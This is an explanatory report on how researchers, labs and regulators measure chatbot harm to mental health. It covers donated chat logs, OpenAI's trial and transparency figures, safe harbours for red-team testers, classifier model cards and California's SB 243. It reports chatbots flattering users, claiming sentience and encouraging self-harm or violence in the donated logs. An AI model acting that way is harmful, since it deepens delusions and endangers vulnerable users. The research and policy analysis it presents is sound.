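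The trial was also far too small to detect serious harm. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. At that rate, a group of 981 people would on average contain fewer than one such person. An average score would also hide harm to so few people. If one participant in 100 became two points lonelier on the four-point scale and nobody else changed, the average would rise by 0.02, which could easily happen by chance in groups of 109. Somebody who fell seriously ill in the second week would probably have stopped answering questionnaires and been among the 1,558 people who did not finish.

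OpenAI staff led the main report, and no outsider can repeat the platform study. But the two teams registered the trial's questions in advance, which makes it harder to quietly omit an unwelcome result. OpenAI also published its classifier prompts, so other researchers can use them on conversations they have access to.

Phang and colleagues think users should opt in to any experiment on their emotional wellbeing. That is a sensible rule for new experiments, but OpenAI could still look for signs of harm in the A/B tests it already runs on new models and tell outsiders what it finds.

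### Nineteen donated logs

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) avoided the labs by asking users for their own records. Between September 2025 and January 2026, they ran an online survey of people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. They advertised it through public announcements, a private social media site and word of mouth, and journalists referred some people whose stories they had investigated. The Human Line Project, the Montreal support group, supplied other logs with the owners' consent, after removing identifying details.

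The team excluded logs that were not in English, files it could not easily process, and logs with no sign of delusions. That left 19 people and 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The median conversation had 14 messages but the average was 82, so some must have been far longer than most.

After reading samples of the logs, the researchers, who included a psychiatrist, drew up 53 codes, or labels for what a user or chatbot does in a message. They reduced these to 28:

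| Group | Number of codes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 6 | Chatbot gives the user's ideas grand significance |
| Relationship | 4 | User or chatbot expresses romantic interest |
| Harm to self or others | 8 | Chatbot discourages self-harm |
| Delusional content | 8 | Chatbot presents itself as sentient |
| Mental health | 2 | User describes feeling isolated |

A Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, then scored every message from 0 to 10 on the relevant codes, with the three preceding messages as context. A score of 7 usually counted as a match, but most codes about harm required a 9. On 560 test messages, the model's labels matched the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time. Its kappa of 0.57 was close to the 0.61 between human raters. But its kappa was 0.08, barely better than chance, on whether the chatbot misrepresented its abilities.

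Moore and colleagues put the share of chatbot messages that were sycophantic at more than 70% in one part of their paper and more than 80% in another. Chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and 15.5% of users' messages showed delusional thinking. When either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation lasted more than twice as long on average. It's impossible to tell from the logs whether romantic talk keeps people chatting or people who chat for hours become romantic.

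Two of the researchers read every message that the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of 81 as suicidal and 82 of 133 as violent. These are minimums, because the check removed false alarms but did not look for messages the model had missed. Chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to help after 56.4% of the suicidal messages, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 9.9%, or about seven messages. They discouraged violence after only 16.7% of the violent messages and encouraged it after a third. (Another passage puts encouragement of violence at 17%, which looks like a mix-up with the figure for discouragement.)

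Donated logs are strong evidence of what a chatbot wrote to particular people. They can't show how often such harm occurs, because the 19 people came forward after being harmed and the team kept only logs that contained delusions. They also can't show that flattery caused the delusions, because someone who spent a year with the same flattering model and stayed well might have a very similar log but would have had no reason to donate it. The logs may also lack deleted conversations and chats with other companies' models, and they came without medical records. One of the 19 users died by suicide. When a user has died, researchers depend on someone else having the log and being willing to share it.

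Moore and colleagues ask labs to share anonymised records of adverse events with independent researchers and health authorities through secure repositories. They also ask labs to share borderline cases, in which the pattern of use was worrying but nobody reported harm, and to publish their own safety research whatever the results.

The borderline cases may be the more valuable part of the request. Suppose 1,000 people wrote to a chatbot as Dana did, and 50 of them were hospitalized. Researchers would learn much more by comparing the 50 with the other 950 than by studying the 50 alone. But to identify the 50, they would need reports or follow-up surveys as well as a repository of conversations.

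### Grants, data rooms and tests

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* offered independent researchers up to $2 million in total, in grants of $5,000 to $100,000. OpenAI received more than 1,000 applications, and a panel of its own researchers and experts chose the winners. If OpenAI spent the full $2 million on maximum grants, it would fund 20 applications, or less than 2%.

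*Beware of OpenAI's Grantwashing on AI Harms*, an opinion piece in Tech Policy Press, compares these sums with the US National Institute of Mental Health's median project grant, which was $642,918 in 2024. Good studies of mental harm need large samples, access to patients and support for people at risk, and $100,000 covers little of this. The piece's better point is that OpenAI withheld its records of how people use its products. A small grant could be very useful if it came with those records, because collecting data is often the expensive part.

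A secure data room would let researchers analyze such records on a controlled system without taking them away. Staff would check that the results identified nobody before releasing them. No lab appears to offer one for conversations with people in distress. Anthropic has worked with outside researchers through Clio, but those researchers cannot use it to follow one person's decline.

The law could force labs to open their records. In December 2025, European regulators were still deciding whether the EU's Digital Services Act would require OpenAI to do so, according to Tech Policy Press. Lawsuits also reveal conversations, but lawyers choose the ones that help their case, and a judge may keep them sealed.

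Researchers can test a model from outside without any of these records. They can simulate a user in crisis, as Transluce did, and publish how the model replies. Morrin and colleagues point out that most such tests do not draw on data about real harms. Testers could use donated logs to learn what a conversation looks like after a user and a model have encouraged each other for three weeks. Even a realistic test can't show how many users have such conversations or what happens to those users afterwards. Testers who reach the model through its programming interface may also miss features of the consumer app, such as memory.

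### What stands in the way of sharing

People can still be identified from an intimate conversation after their names are removed. In a city of a million people, about 6,500 might be 41-year-old women. If one in 100 of them has bipolar disorder, that leaves 65, and probably only one of those went into hospital on 14 March after planning to put her savings into a business. Dana's sister would recognise her from those details.

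Researchers can remove or blur such details, but a psychiatrist may need the date and the business plan. A data room is better, because trained people can read the full text there without taking a copy. The contract can forbid them to identify anyone and make their university liable if they do. Researchers who need only counts can run classifiers and keep the labels, as OpenAI did. Moore and colleagues have published their codes and software but will not release the full logs. Morrin and colleagues also keep the original accounts private, and consider requests for the coded data under a separate agreement.

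A ticked box is not enough to establish consent. Dana might agree to share everything while she is manic and be horrified a month later, so researchers should ask her again once she is well and let her withdraw. Her chats may also describe her sister, who has not consented. Studies of children need a parent's permission as well as the child's agreement, and a plan for what to do if a child reveals that they are in danger. OpenAI's *Teen development research grants* asks applicants to explain how they would handle all of this. A lab could reasonably hold its own research to the same standard.

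Requiring consent also changes who is in the sample. OpenAI's platform study compared survey answers with classifier labels for only about 400 people, even though answering the survey took just a few clicks.

Trade secrets are a weaker reason to refuse access. Records may reveal a model's standing instructions or how a classifier works, but a data room can hide these from researchers who don't need them. The contract can give the lab a fixed period, such as 30 days, to remove trade secrets from a draft, and can have an outside arbitrator settle disputes. It should not let the lab remove findings because they are embarrassing.

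The lab's lawyers will probably worry most about lawsuits, since a study showing that a model encouraged delusions would help anyone suing over that harm. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a possible solution in which a company that looks for problems systematically, discloses them promptly and corrects them would receive reduced penalties or immunity, with exceptions for certain serious or bad-faith cases. Reducing or waiving a regulator's fines on these terms makes sense. Preventing an injured user from claiming compensation would be much harder to justify, because the user would then bear the loss in order to encourage the lab to be open.

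### Legal protection for testers

Outside researchers who test models face legal risks. A lab's terms may ban "reverse engineering" or automated data collection, and a broad reading of either ban could cover ordinary testing. A tester who poses as a suicidal teenager may also lose their account.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) asks labs for two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a lab would not sue people who test its models in good faith and follow established rules for disclosing problems. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not close their accounts. The main condition is that the lab must not be the only judge of good faith. According to the version on the Knight First Amendment Institute's website, Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over that question at the time. The same version says that OpenAI, Google and Meta paid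 for reports of security flaws, but that existing protections did not cover safety research.

If testers register their accounts under the technical safe harbour, the lab knows which conversations are tests and could, even unintentionally, treat them differently from a real teenager's. Researchers could instead test from ordinary accounts and have the lab restore any that it closes. Reviewers would then spend some time on fictitious users, which seems acceptable if there are few tests.

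Little had changed a year later, when Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection to outside testers. The following month, Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) summarised a fuller proposal by 34 authors. The proposal combines legal protection with rewards for reports, a standard report form and a central office to forward reports.

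A flaw report describes the model's behaviour, so a tester can file one even if nobody has been harmed. A tester who got the same reply about tablets as Dana would name the system, give the time, explain how to reproduce the reply and say which policy it breaks. The tester should also state how often the reply appears. Because models from different labs often share flaws, the central office would send the report to every company likely to be affected. It would make the report public after a delay.

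Software security researchers delay publishing the flaws they find so that companies can fix them before criminals exploit them. The case for delay is weaker when a chatbot tells patients to stop their medication, because criminals gain little from knowing this and patients would benefit from an immediate warning.

Labs have adopted parts of these proposals. In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that runs reward schemes for finding software flaws, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing and to support researchers if somebody else does, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. CyberScoop named no lab that had signed up at the launch, and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic generally kept tighter control of outside testing.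 OpenAI selects the members of its testing network and commissions their work. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them to coordinate the timing with it.

In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty, which pays for reports of safety problems as well as security flaws. It focuses on AI agents, account integrity and the company's secrets. Other flaws may qualify case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A reply that tells a patient to stop taking medication might qualify. A model gradually convincing a lonely man that he has discovered new physics probably would not, because nobody has a discrete fix for it.

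### When the lab pays

Much of the research on chatbots and mental health has some financial connection to an AI lab. Hamilton Morrin and Thomas Pollak, who helped write the King's College London study of 185 accounts, declare OpenAI funding for unrelated mental health research and state that OpenAI had no role in the study. OpenAI gave Moore and colleagues a gift and free use of its models, and Google gave them free use of Gemini.

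There is no sign that the money softened either set of findings. Morrin and colleagues report that 68.1% of their accounts involved ChatGPT, and Moore and colleagues describe OpenAI's product encouraging violence. But a funder can influence research without changing the results. Researchers who hope for another grant may choose a safer question, and a lab can choose whom to fund. In its *EMEA Youth and Wellbeing Grant*, OpenAI gives high weight to a project's potential to influence policy, practice or product design. That favours practical work, which is often a good thing, over studies that might find the product harmful without offering a remedy.

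Meta's history is a reason for caution. Tech Policy Press reports that in 2019 the company announced $50,000 grants to six scientists studying Instagram and wellbeing. According to a court ruling it quotes, Meta's leaders were meanwhile pressing the company's own researchers to "amend their research to limit Meta's potential liability". The outside scientists may have done excellent work without knowing what Meta's staff had found.

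Declaring a conflict of interest informs readers but does not reduce the conflict. Labs could pay into a common fund and let a public research council choose the projects, so that scientists would not owe their grants to the company they study. Researchers can also keep people with a conflict away from the decisions that require the most judgement. In the King's College study, Morrin was the third rater, who settled disagreements between the first two. The head of the Human Line Project, whose interests might bias the results in the opposite direction, was a co-author but did not rate the accounts. Someone with no connection to either organisation would have been a better choice for the deciding vote.

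## What labs publish, compared with platform transparency reports

Few outsiders will ever work with an AI lab's records, so most people have to judge a lab by the figures it chooses to publish. Social media companies have published such figures for much longer, in periodic transparency reports on harmful content, enforcement and government requests. The labs have adopted this format, and their reports have several of the same faults.

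### What each lab counts

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives five totals for January to June 2026. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for child exploitation reports, covering 126,226 pieces of content. Governments sent OpenAI 620 requests for account data other than content, 146 requests for content, and 28 emergency requests.

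OpenAI counts fewer pieces of content than reports, even though a report can include several images. Unless it counts repeated images only once, at least 371 reports included no content.

The NCMEC total is by far the largest on the page, but most of it doesn't measure harm to users. OpenAI checks uploads against known abuse images and runs a classifier to find new ones, according to its *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse*. A person who uploads such an image is a suspect, and the child in it may never have used ChatGPT. None of the five totals counts users who died, were hospitalized or lost their families.

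The total has also grown quickly. Wired reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had sent 947 reports in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025, about 80 times as many. OpenAI attributed the increase to more capacity for reviewing and reporting, new ways to upload images, and more users. The increase is therefore not a reliable measure of how much abuse grew.

Labs also publish test results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* card is unusually clear about which images its detection rate covers. An automated grader judges each test image ten times, and the consensus decides which images break the rules. The detection rate is the share of those images that OpenAI's safety software caught by checking either the user's request or the finished image. If the grader finds 1,000 bad images, the image check catches 900 and the request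 check catches 40 of the rest, the rate is 94%. Images that the grader wrongly passes aren't counted, so a lenient grader can make the software look better than it is. The rate also describes only test images, and the mix of requests from real users may be quite different.

| Publisher | What it counts | How often | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reports to NCMEC; government requests | Every six months | None |
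| OpenAI | Referrals to police over violence | Once, for July to September 2026 | None |
| OpenAI | Users and messages with signs of distress | Once, in October 2025 | Weekly users; messages |
| OpenAI | Results of safety tests | With major models | Test cases |
| Anthropic | Banned accounts, appeals, reports to NCMEC, government requests | Every six months | None for most |
| Anthropic | Conversations with signs of vulnerability or harm | Irregularly | Sampled conversations |
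| Google | Reports to NCMEC and government requests across its services | Every six months | None |
| Meta | Content removed from Facebook and Instagram, and how often people saw such content | Quarterly | Views, for some categories |
| Character.AI | No regular figures apparent | | |

Anthropic, Google and Meta also publish test results for major models. Google and Meta don't appear to separate their chatbots from their other services in the counts above, so a reader can't tell how many of Google's reports to NCMEC involved Gemini.

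Most of the figures that labs publish regularly lack a denominator, and labs have released figures with a useful one only once or irregularly. No lab publishes a regular count of serious adverse events among its users. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky welcome the safety commitments of OpenAI's new mode for under-18s but ask for evidence that they work. Existing reports contain very little evidence of this kind.

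### Over 200 referrals

OpenAI wrote on 30 October 2026 that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter, and that these were helping to disrupt violent plots. The post is listed on its *Safety* news page as "Community safety report and new protections for teens".

Rijo points out that the post doesn't break the referrals down by country or agency, or separate threats against particular people from broader plots. It also doesn't give the number of arrests, charges or users, or any figures from an earlier quarter for comparison. As evidence that the referrals work, OpenAI links to two news stories, one about the Brazilian farmer, who faces no charges, and the other about a cyberstalking case in Florida. A referral can save a life without leading to a charge, but two cases that OpenAI chose are weak evidence for a claim about more than 200 referrals.

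ChatGPT has over a billion weekly users, so the count works out at roughly one referral for every five million of them. That sounds low, but nobody outside the company can say whether it is too low. Two invented labs show why:

| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts its reviewers read | 300 | 30,000 |
| Referrals to police | 200 | 200 |
| Police found a real danger | 20 | 150 |
| Police found no danger | 150 | 20 |
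| Police never told the lab | 30 | 30 |

Both labs could truthfully report 200 referrals, even though most of Lab A's send police after harmless people and Lab B is usually right. Even the full table wouldn't show how many dangerous users each lab missed.

A rise to 300 next quarter would be just as hard to interpret. There might be more violent users, more users overall, a better classifier or looser criteria, and OpenAI did loosen its criteria in 2026. The following figures would make the count far more useful:

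- the number of accounts that software flagged, that a person read and that OpenAI banned for violence, alongside the number of active users;
- referrals by region, and the share that involved an identifiable victim;
- the typical time between the first flag and the referral;
- what the police found, including how often they never told OpenAI;
- cases in which reviewers recommended a referral and a manager refused; and
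- later attacks by people whose accounts OpenAI had flagged but not referred.

Tumbler Ridge would appear in the last of these. OpenAI would have to group countries with very few referrals into regions, since a single case in a small country could identify the person. That risk is a poor reason to publish only a worldwide total.

OpenAI's Community Safety Report (called the "Community Safeguards Report" in the opening paragraph of the company's post) could supply some of this. OpenAI promises the first edition in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, and a new one every six months after that. The company says it will include anonymised examples, policy changes and "relevant data", but Rijo notes that OpenAI hasn't committed to any particular measure. OpenAI describes the subject as violence prevention "and other community safety issues", so it is unclear whether the report will cover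 users who are a danger only to themselves.

Half-year totals would be hard to interpret even if OpenAI published them. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) explains that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone fixates on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such endings. The company planned to start introducing these safeguards within weeks of the post. The first report will therefore combine months before and after the change, but monthly figures would let readers separate the two periods.

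OpenAI estimates users' ages from signals such as their behaviour, and an adult it wrongly treats as a teenager can prove their age through an outside company. OpenAI could publish how many adults do this each month, which would be a useful measure of error. The number would be a minimum, because some adults won't bother and others won't want to share their documents.

### How the platforms learned to count

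Transparency reports originally covered government requests. Google started publishing requests for user data and content removal in 2010. Twitter followed in 2012 and Facebook in 2013, the year Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American surveillance. The companies wanted to reassure users that they didn't hand over data lightly. OpenAI's count of 620 requests is the same kind of disclosure.

Figures about the companies' own enforcement came later. In spring 2018, under pressure over terrorism, hate speech and election interference, YouTube and Facebook each began to publish regular counts of what they removed. Their reports came to rely on three measures:

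- Items removed is the number of posts, videos or comments that the platform took down or otherwise acted on.
- The proactive rate is the share of those items that the platform found before any user complained.
- Prevalence is the share of all views that were views of content that broke the rules. The platform takes a random sample of views and has reviewers check what people saw.

Facebook estimated in late 2020 that hate speech made up 0.10 to 0.11% of views. YouTube began publishing a similar measure in 2021.

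The number of items removed is the easiest of the three to understand and probably the least informative. In this invented example, a platform improves its software between two quarters, each with 100 billion total views.

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts | 100,000 | 80,000 |
| Posts removed | 40,000 | 64,000 |
| Average views before removal | 500 | 50 |
| Average views of posts that stay up | 1,000 | 1,000 |
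| Total harmful views | 80 million | 19.2 million |
| Prevalence | 0.08% | 0.019% |

Removals rise by 60%, although there are fewer harmful posts and people see them 76% less often. A journalist who saw only the removal count might report a surge in harmful content. Conversely, if the platform dismissed half its reviewers, removals would fall, and it could present the fall as good news.

Child safety figures have the same problem. *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), from ROOST, a nonprofit that builds free safety software, warns that reports may increase as more companies get better tools, even if abuse does not. Counts can also fall for administrative reasons. Reports to NCMEC fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, partly because NCMEC had begun to let companies bundle reports about the same viral image. The 2024 reports covered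 29.2 million separate incidents, so the true decline was less than half as large as it first appeared.

Prevalence is a better measure because it reflects what people saw, but its great weakness is that it averages over everyone. A platform could report a prevalence of 0.05% and still show a few children almost nothing but violating posts. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died by suicide in 2017. Her inquest heard that in her last six months she had saved, liked or shared about 16,300 posts on Instagram, and that 2,100 of them, about 13%, concerned suicide, self-harm or depression. Meta's representative told the inquest that most of the posts shown to her in court were safe for teenagers, and apologised for those that had broken the rules. Prevalence counts only violations, so it would have excluded the posts she called safe.

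A chatbot reply usually has one reader, who has normally read it by the time the lab flags it, so removing it achieves little. Labs therefore need different measures from platforms. The closest equivalent to prevalence is the share of conversations that contain a bad reply, or the share of users who receive one. Labs should also publish how those replies are distributed across users. If one conversation in a thousand contains a dangerous reply, the harm is much greater when those conversations are concentrated among people who are becoming ill than when they are scattered among people who dismiss the replies.

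The proactive rate would be misleading for a lab. Hardly anyone who is harmed knows how to report it, so the lab's own software would find nearly every case the lab knew about. If no one reported Dana's admission to hospital, it would not lower the rate. A lab could announce that it finds 99% of cases before anyone complains, when the rate was high mainly because it is hard to complain.

### What the platforms left out

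Facebook's proactive rate had this fault. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave US regulators and the Wall Street Journal thousands of pages of internal company documents. One estimated that Facebook acted on as little as 3 to 5% of the hate speech on its platform. Facebook's public reports for the same year gave a proactive rate for hate speech above 95%.

Both figures can be true. Suppose users post a million hateful comments and the platform removes 40,000, of which its software found 38,000 before anyone complained. The platform has removed 4% of the hate speech, with a proactive rate of 95%. Many readers surely mistook the proactive rate for the share of hate speech removed, and Facebook had little reason to correct them.

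Facebook replied that removals were the wrong focus. Guy Rosen, then its vice president of integrity, wrote that the prevalence of hate speech had fallen by almost half in three quarters, to about 0.05% of views, partly because the company made hateful posts less visible without deleting them. His argument was reasonable, since a post that nobody sees does little damage, but Facebook had promoted the proactive rate for years.

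The documents about teenagers were more damaging. According to an internal slide from 2019, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure applied only to girls who already had such issues, and that some of its studies had as few as 40 participants. It added that for 11 of 12 problems, including loneliness and anxiety, girls who struggled with the problem were more likely to say Instagram helped than made things worse.

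The Journal and Facebook also used different denominators for suicidal thoughts. The Journal reported that among teenagers who had had such thoughts, 6% of American users and 13% of British users traced them to Instagram. Facebook said this was about 1% of all the teenagers it had surveyed. Both figures can be correct, and 1% of Instagram's teenage users would still be a very large number of children. If Facebook had published the research when it was new, outsiders could have debated the sample sizes and denominators then, but they only learned of it two years later from a whistleblower.

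Meta also ran a survey that asked Instagram users about their bad experiences. In a 2023 lawsuit, dozens of US states compared the survey's results with the company's public reports. According to the states, Meta had reported that under 0.05% of views on Instagram were of content that broke its rules on suicide and self-injury. In the survey, roughly 8% of users aged 13 to 15 said they had seen self-harm on Instagram in the previous week. Meta replied that the two methods measure different things.

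The published figure and the survey result could both be accurate. If a teenager sees 1,000 posts a week and each has a 0.05% chance of breaking the rules, the probability of seeing at least one that does is 1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 39%. The survey also included posts that teenagers found upsetting but Meta's rules allowed. The smaller number Meta published was not false, but it left parents with the impression that such content was very rare, while Meta had evidence that many children came across it.

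Court filings made public in November 2025 describe another unpublished study. Reuters reported that participants who gave up Facebook for a week said they felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. The plaintiffs accuse Meta of burying the result, while Meta says it stopped the project because the method was flawed. The objection has some merit, because people who know they have quit a website may well expect to feel better. Meta could still have published the study with that caveat and let others judge it.

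An outside audit might not have revealed any of this. Meta hired the accounting firm EY to examine its enforcement figures for late 2021, and EY concluded that they were fairly stated. Such an audit checks whether a company followed its own definitions and calculated its figures correctly. EY did not have to check the survey or the abandoned study. Labs that want credit for an audit should let the auditor see the measurements they decided not to publish.

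### A classifier with its error rates

OpenAI has published much more about one of its child safety tools than about how it detects suicidal users. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, from 16 November 2026, introduced a new image classifier, which approved organisations can use for free. On the same day, OpenAI (2026) released a model card for the classifier. Model cards describe how developers built and tested a model and where it fails. ROOST calls this card the first for any classifier of child sexual abuse material.

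Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that, on images users had uploaded, the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly as many abusive ones. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 300 were abusive, the new one would flag 520, of which about 300 would be abusive. Precision would rise from 30% to about 58%, which fits OpenAI's statement that a flagged image is about twice as likely to show abuse. A transparency report that gave only the number of flags would show a fall of nearly half even if the amount of abuse had not changed.

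Three companies tested the classifier before its release, but they reported different measures, which are easy to confuse and cannot be ranked or averaged. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material, which is a measure of precision. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations, which is recall for one type of image. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, a rate that depends on the company's rules as well as on the classifier.

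*OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) highlights the most troubling figures. The main signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5 to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the test. It therefore missed about 39% of the first group and 10 to 16% of the others, which made it two and a half to four times as likely to miss an image tagged as showing a Black child. An overall recall figure would not have shown this disparity.

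Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI for publishing the gap and expect the company to find the cause and show improvement. They add that US racial categories are a poor proxy for a child's appearance, and that the gap will matter in practice only if the test images resemble real ones. OpenAI looks worse than its competitors here mainly because it published the gap. Other developers publish no comparable cards, so outsiders cannot tell whether their classifiers do better.

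ROOST mentions further weaknesses that the card acknowledges. The classifier performs less well on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI hasn't tested it on video. Precision can also be far lower in everyday use, where abusive images are rarer than in a test. A classifier with 90% recall and 99% specificity would have a precision of about 99% if half the images were abusive, but below 1% if one in 10,000 were.

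Both of these assessments come from people with a stake in the tool. ROOST worked with OpenAI to connect the classifier to its own software, and ROOST's president, Camille François, co-wrote the Tech Policy Press article with four others. Their praise for the card therefore deserves slightly less weight, but they prominently report its worst result, which readers can check in the card.

A model card for a suicide classifier would be more relevant to users' safety and would not be hard to design. It could report recall for plain and for indirect statements, broken down by language, age and length of conversation. It could also show how often the classifier flags novelists, nurses, or people describing a crisis they recovered from years ago. *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) extends the case for such cards to models that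 flag self-harm, which mostly lack standard documentation.

François and colleagues answer two common objections to publishing how well a classifier works. The first is that revealing its weaknesses helps people evade it. They reply that abusers find weaknesses anyway, and that a safe system shouldn't depend on any single tool. This objection is even weaker for distress, because most people in despair aren't trying to evade a classifier, though some do hide how they feel. The second objection is that there is no agreed test for comparing results, so whoever publishes first looks bad. They suggest that a trusted organisation hold a secure set of test images, run each developer's classifier on it and return the results in a standard format. A university hospital could do the same with conversations from consenting patients, and no lab would need to see them.

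### A checklist for reading a lab's report

1. What does the lab count? One person can account for several accounts, dozens of conversations and hundreds of flags.
2. Out of how many? A total needs the number of users or conversations in the same period, ideally for each product and age group.
3. Does the figure describe warning signs, bad replies or adverse events?
4. Have the definition, the software or the threshold changed since the last report, and if so, did the lab run the old and new methods side by side?
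5. How often is the classifier wrong? Readers need both precision and recall on real traffic, with separate results for groups it may serve badly.
6. How are the cases distributed? An average can hide a few users who receive most of the dangerous replies.
7. What happened next? For referrals and alerts, the lab should give the outcomes it knows and the number it doesn't.
8. Whom does the figure leave out? Common gaps include business customers, other companies' apps, deleted chats and people who stopped using the product.
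9. Who checked it? An auditor who can see only the published figures can't discover what the lab withheld.
10. Did the lab choose its measures and publication dates in advance? If it chose them after seeing the results, the unflattering ones may be missing.

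## Reporting duties in United States law

Unless a law requires reporting, a lab can choose which figures to publish and stop publishing them at any time. Several US states have passed laws on chatbots since 2025, and some of these laws require companies to report to the authorities. But none clearly requires a company to tell the state that a particular user died or was hospitalized after using its chatbot.

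In advice to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, set out four choices that anyone designing a reporting system for adverse events has to make:

- which events people should report;
- what information a report should contain;
- who has to report, and who may; and
- who receives the reports.

They recommend starting with a few tightly defined harms and adding others later, because systems in other fields have collected so many reports that important ones were overlooked. Developers would have to report, users could report voluntarily, and agencies with the relevant expertise would see the reports. The table shows how the main state laws handle the four choices, with the federal drug rule for comparison.

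| Rule | Event | Information | Who reports | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal drug rule | One serious, unexpected adverse event | Details of the case | Drug company; doctors and patients may | Food and Drug Administration |
| SB 243, California | A crisis notice shown to a user | Yearly total, plus the company's protocols | Company offering a companion chatbot | Office of Suicide Prevention, which posts the data |
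| SB 1119, California | A child's death or serious self-harm | Not specified | Company offering a companion chatbot | A parent |
| SB 53, California | "Critical safety incident" | Date, short description and why it qualifies | Developer of a frontier model; the public may | Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act, New York | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same | Large developer of a frontier model | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

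Bommasani and colleagues also suggest that a developer could earn an exemption from mandatory reporting by testing its model thoroughly before release and publishing a summary. This exemption would be a mistake for harms to individual users. OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 had passed the company's tests, so an exemption might have removed the duty to report in the weeks when reports would have been most useful.

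### SB 243 and the count of crisis notices

Governor Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) on 13 October 2025. The law defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for instance by sustaining a relationship across several conversations. It excludes bots used only for customer service, productivity, internal research or technical help. It also excludes video game characters that can discuss only the game, and some simple voice assistants.

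Character.AI's chatbots clearly fit the definition, and ChatGPT probably does too. The definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of how the company markets it, and people use ChatGPT for more than productivity. Sophie Rottenberg confided for months in a ChatGPT persona she had set up as a therapist. A company could still argue that the law doesn't cover its general-purpose assistant, and no court appears to have decided the question.

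The duties fall on the "operator", meaning whoever makes the chatbot platform available to Californians. When a firm sells a companion app that runs on a lab's model, the firm is the operator and has to file the report. The lab may have no duty to report anything about those conversations.

From 1 July 2027, each operator must send the Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report with three items:

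1. the number of times it referred a user to a crisis service in the previous calendar year;
2. its protocols for detecting, removing and responding to suicidal thoughts expressed by users; and
3. its protocols for preventing the chatbot from replying about suicidal thoughts or actions.

The first reports should therefore cover 2026. The law doesn't specify whether the number is for California or the whole world, so two companies could count differently and both comply.

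The report may include "only" these items, and no personal information. A lab therefore can't use the report to state how many users it has, how many conversations they had, or how many users it knows to have died. The lab can still publish those figures elsewhere. The limit presumably protects privacy, but the total number of users doesn't identify anyone, and the state can't calculate a rate without it.

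SB 243 also requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". The three items they must report to the state don't include the results, so a lab could estimate how many of its users are suicidal and not have to report the number.

The number of crisis notices mostly reflects how a lab has set up its software. For example, OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times. If each of those counted as a referral to a crisis service, they would have added more than 100 to the company's total, while his death would not have changed it. Dana, the invented user with bipolar disorder, never mentions suicide, so her hospital admission wouldn't affect the number either.

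Suppose that a lab lowers the threshold of its classifier between two years:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which users express suicidal thoughts | 100,000 | 80,000 |
| Notices shown in those conversations | 40,000 | 72,000 |
| Notices shown by mistake in other conversations | 10,000 | 108,000 |
| Total in the annual report | 50,000 | 180,000 |
| Suicide attempts among users | 50 | 40 |

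The total more than triples, although there are fewer suicidal conversations and fewer attempts. The lab has also improved, and now shows a notice in 90% of the conversations that need one, up from 40%. A journalist who saw only the annual report might well conclude that the chatbot had become more dangerous. The lab could then halve the total by showing the notice less often to people who have already seen it.

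The July 2025 version of the bill contained more requirements. According to the California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 243* (2025), operators would have had to report how many times they detected suicidal thoughts and how many times the chatbot itself raised the subject. Independent auditors would have checked operators' compliance, and the public would have had access to a summary.

Detected suicidal thoughts are warning signs, so the count of them would also have depended on the classifier. But a lab that reported both detections and notices would have revealed roughly how often it detected a crisis without showing a notice. Clinicians often ask patients directly whether they are thinking of killing themselves. Counting how often a chatbot raised suicide would have made one that did the same look worse than one that ignored the signs. Audits might have caught some of these problems.

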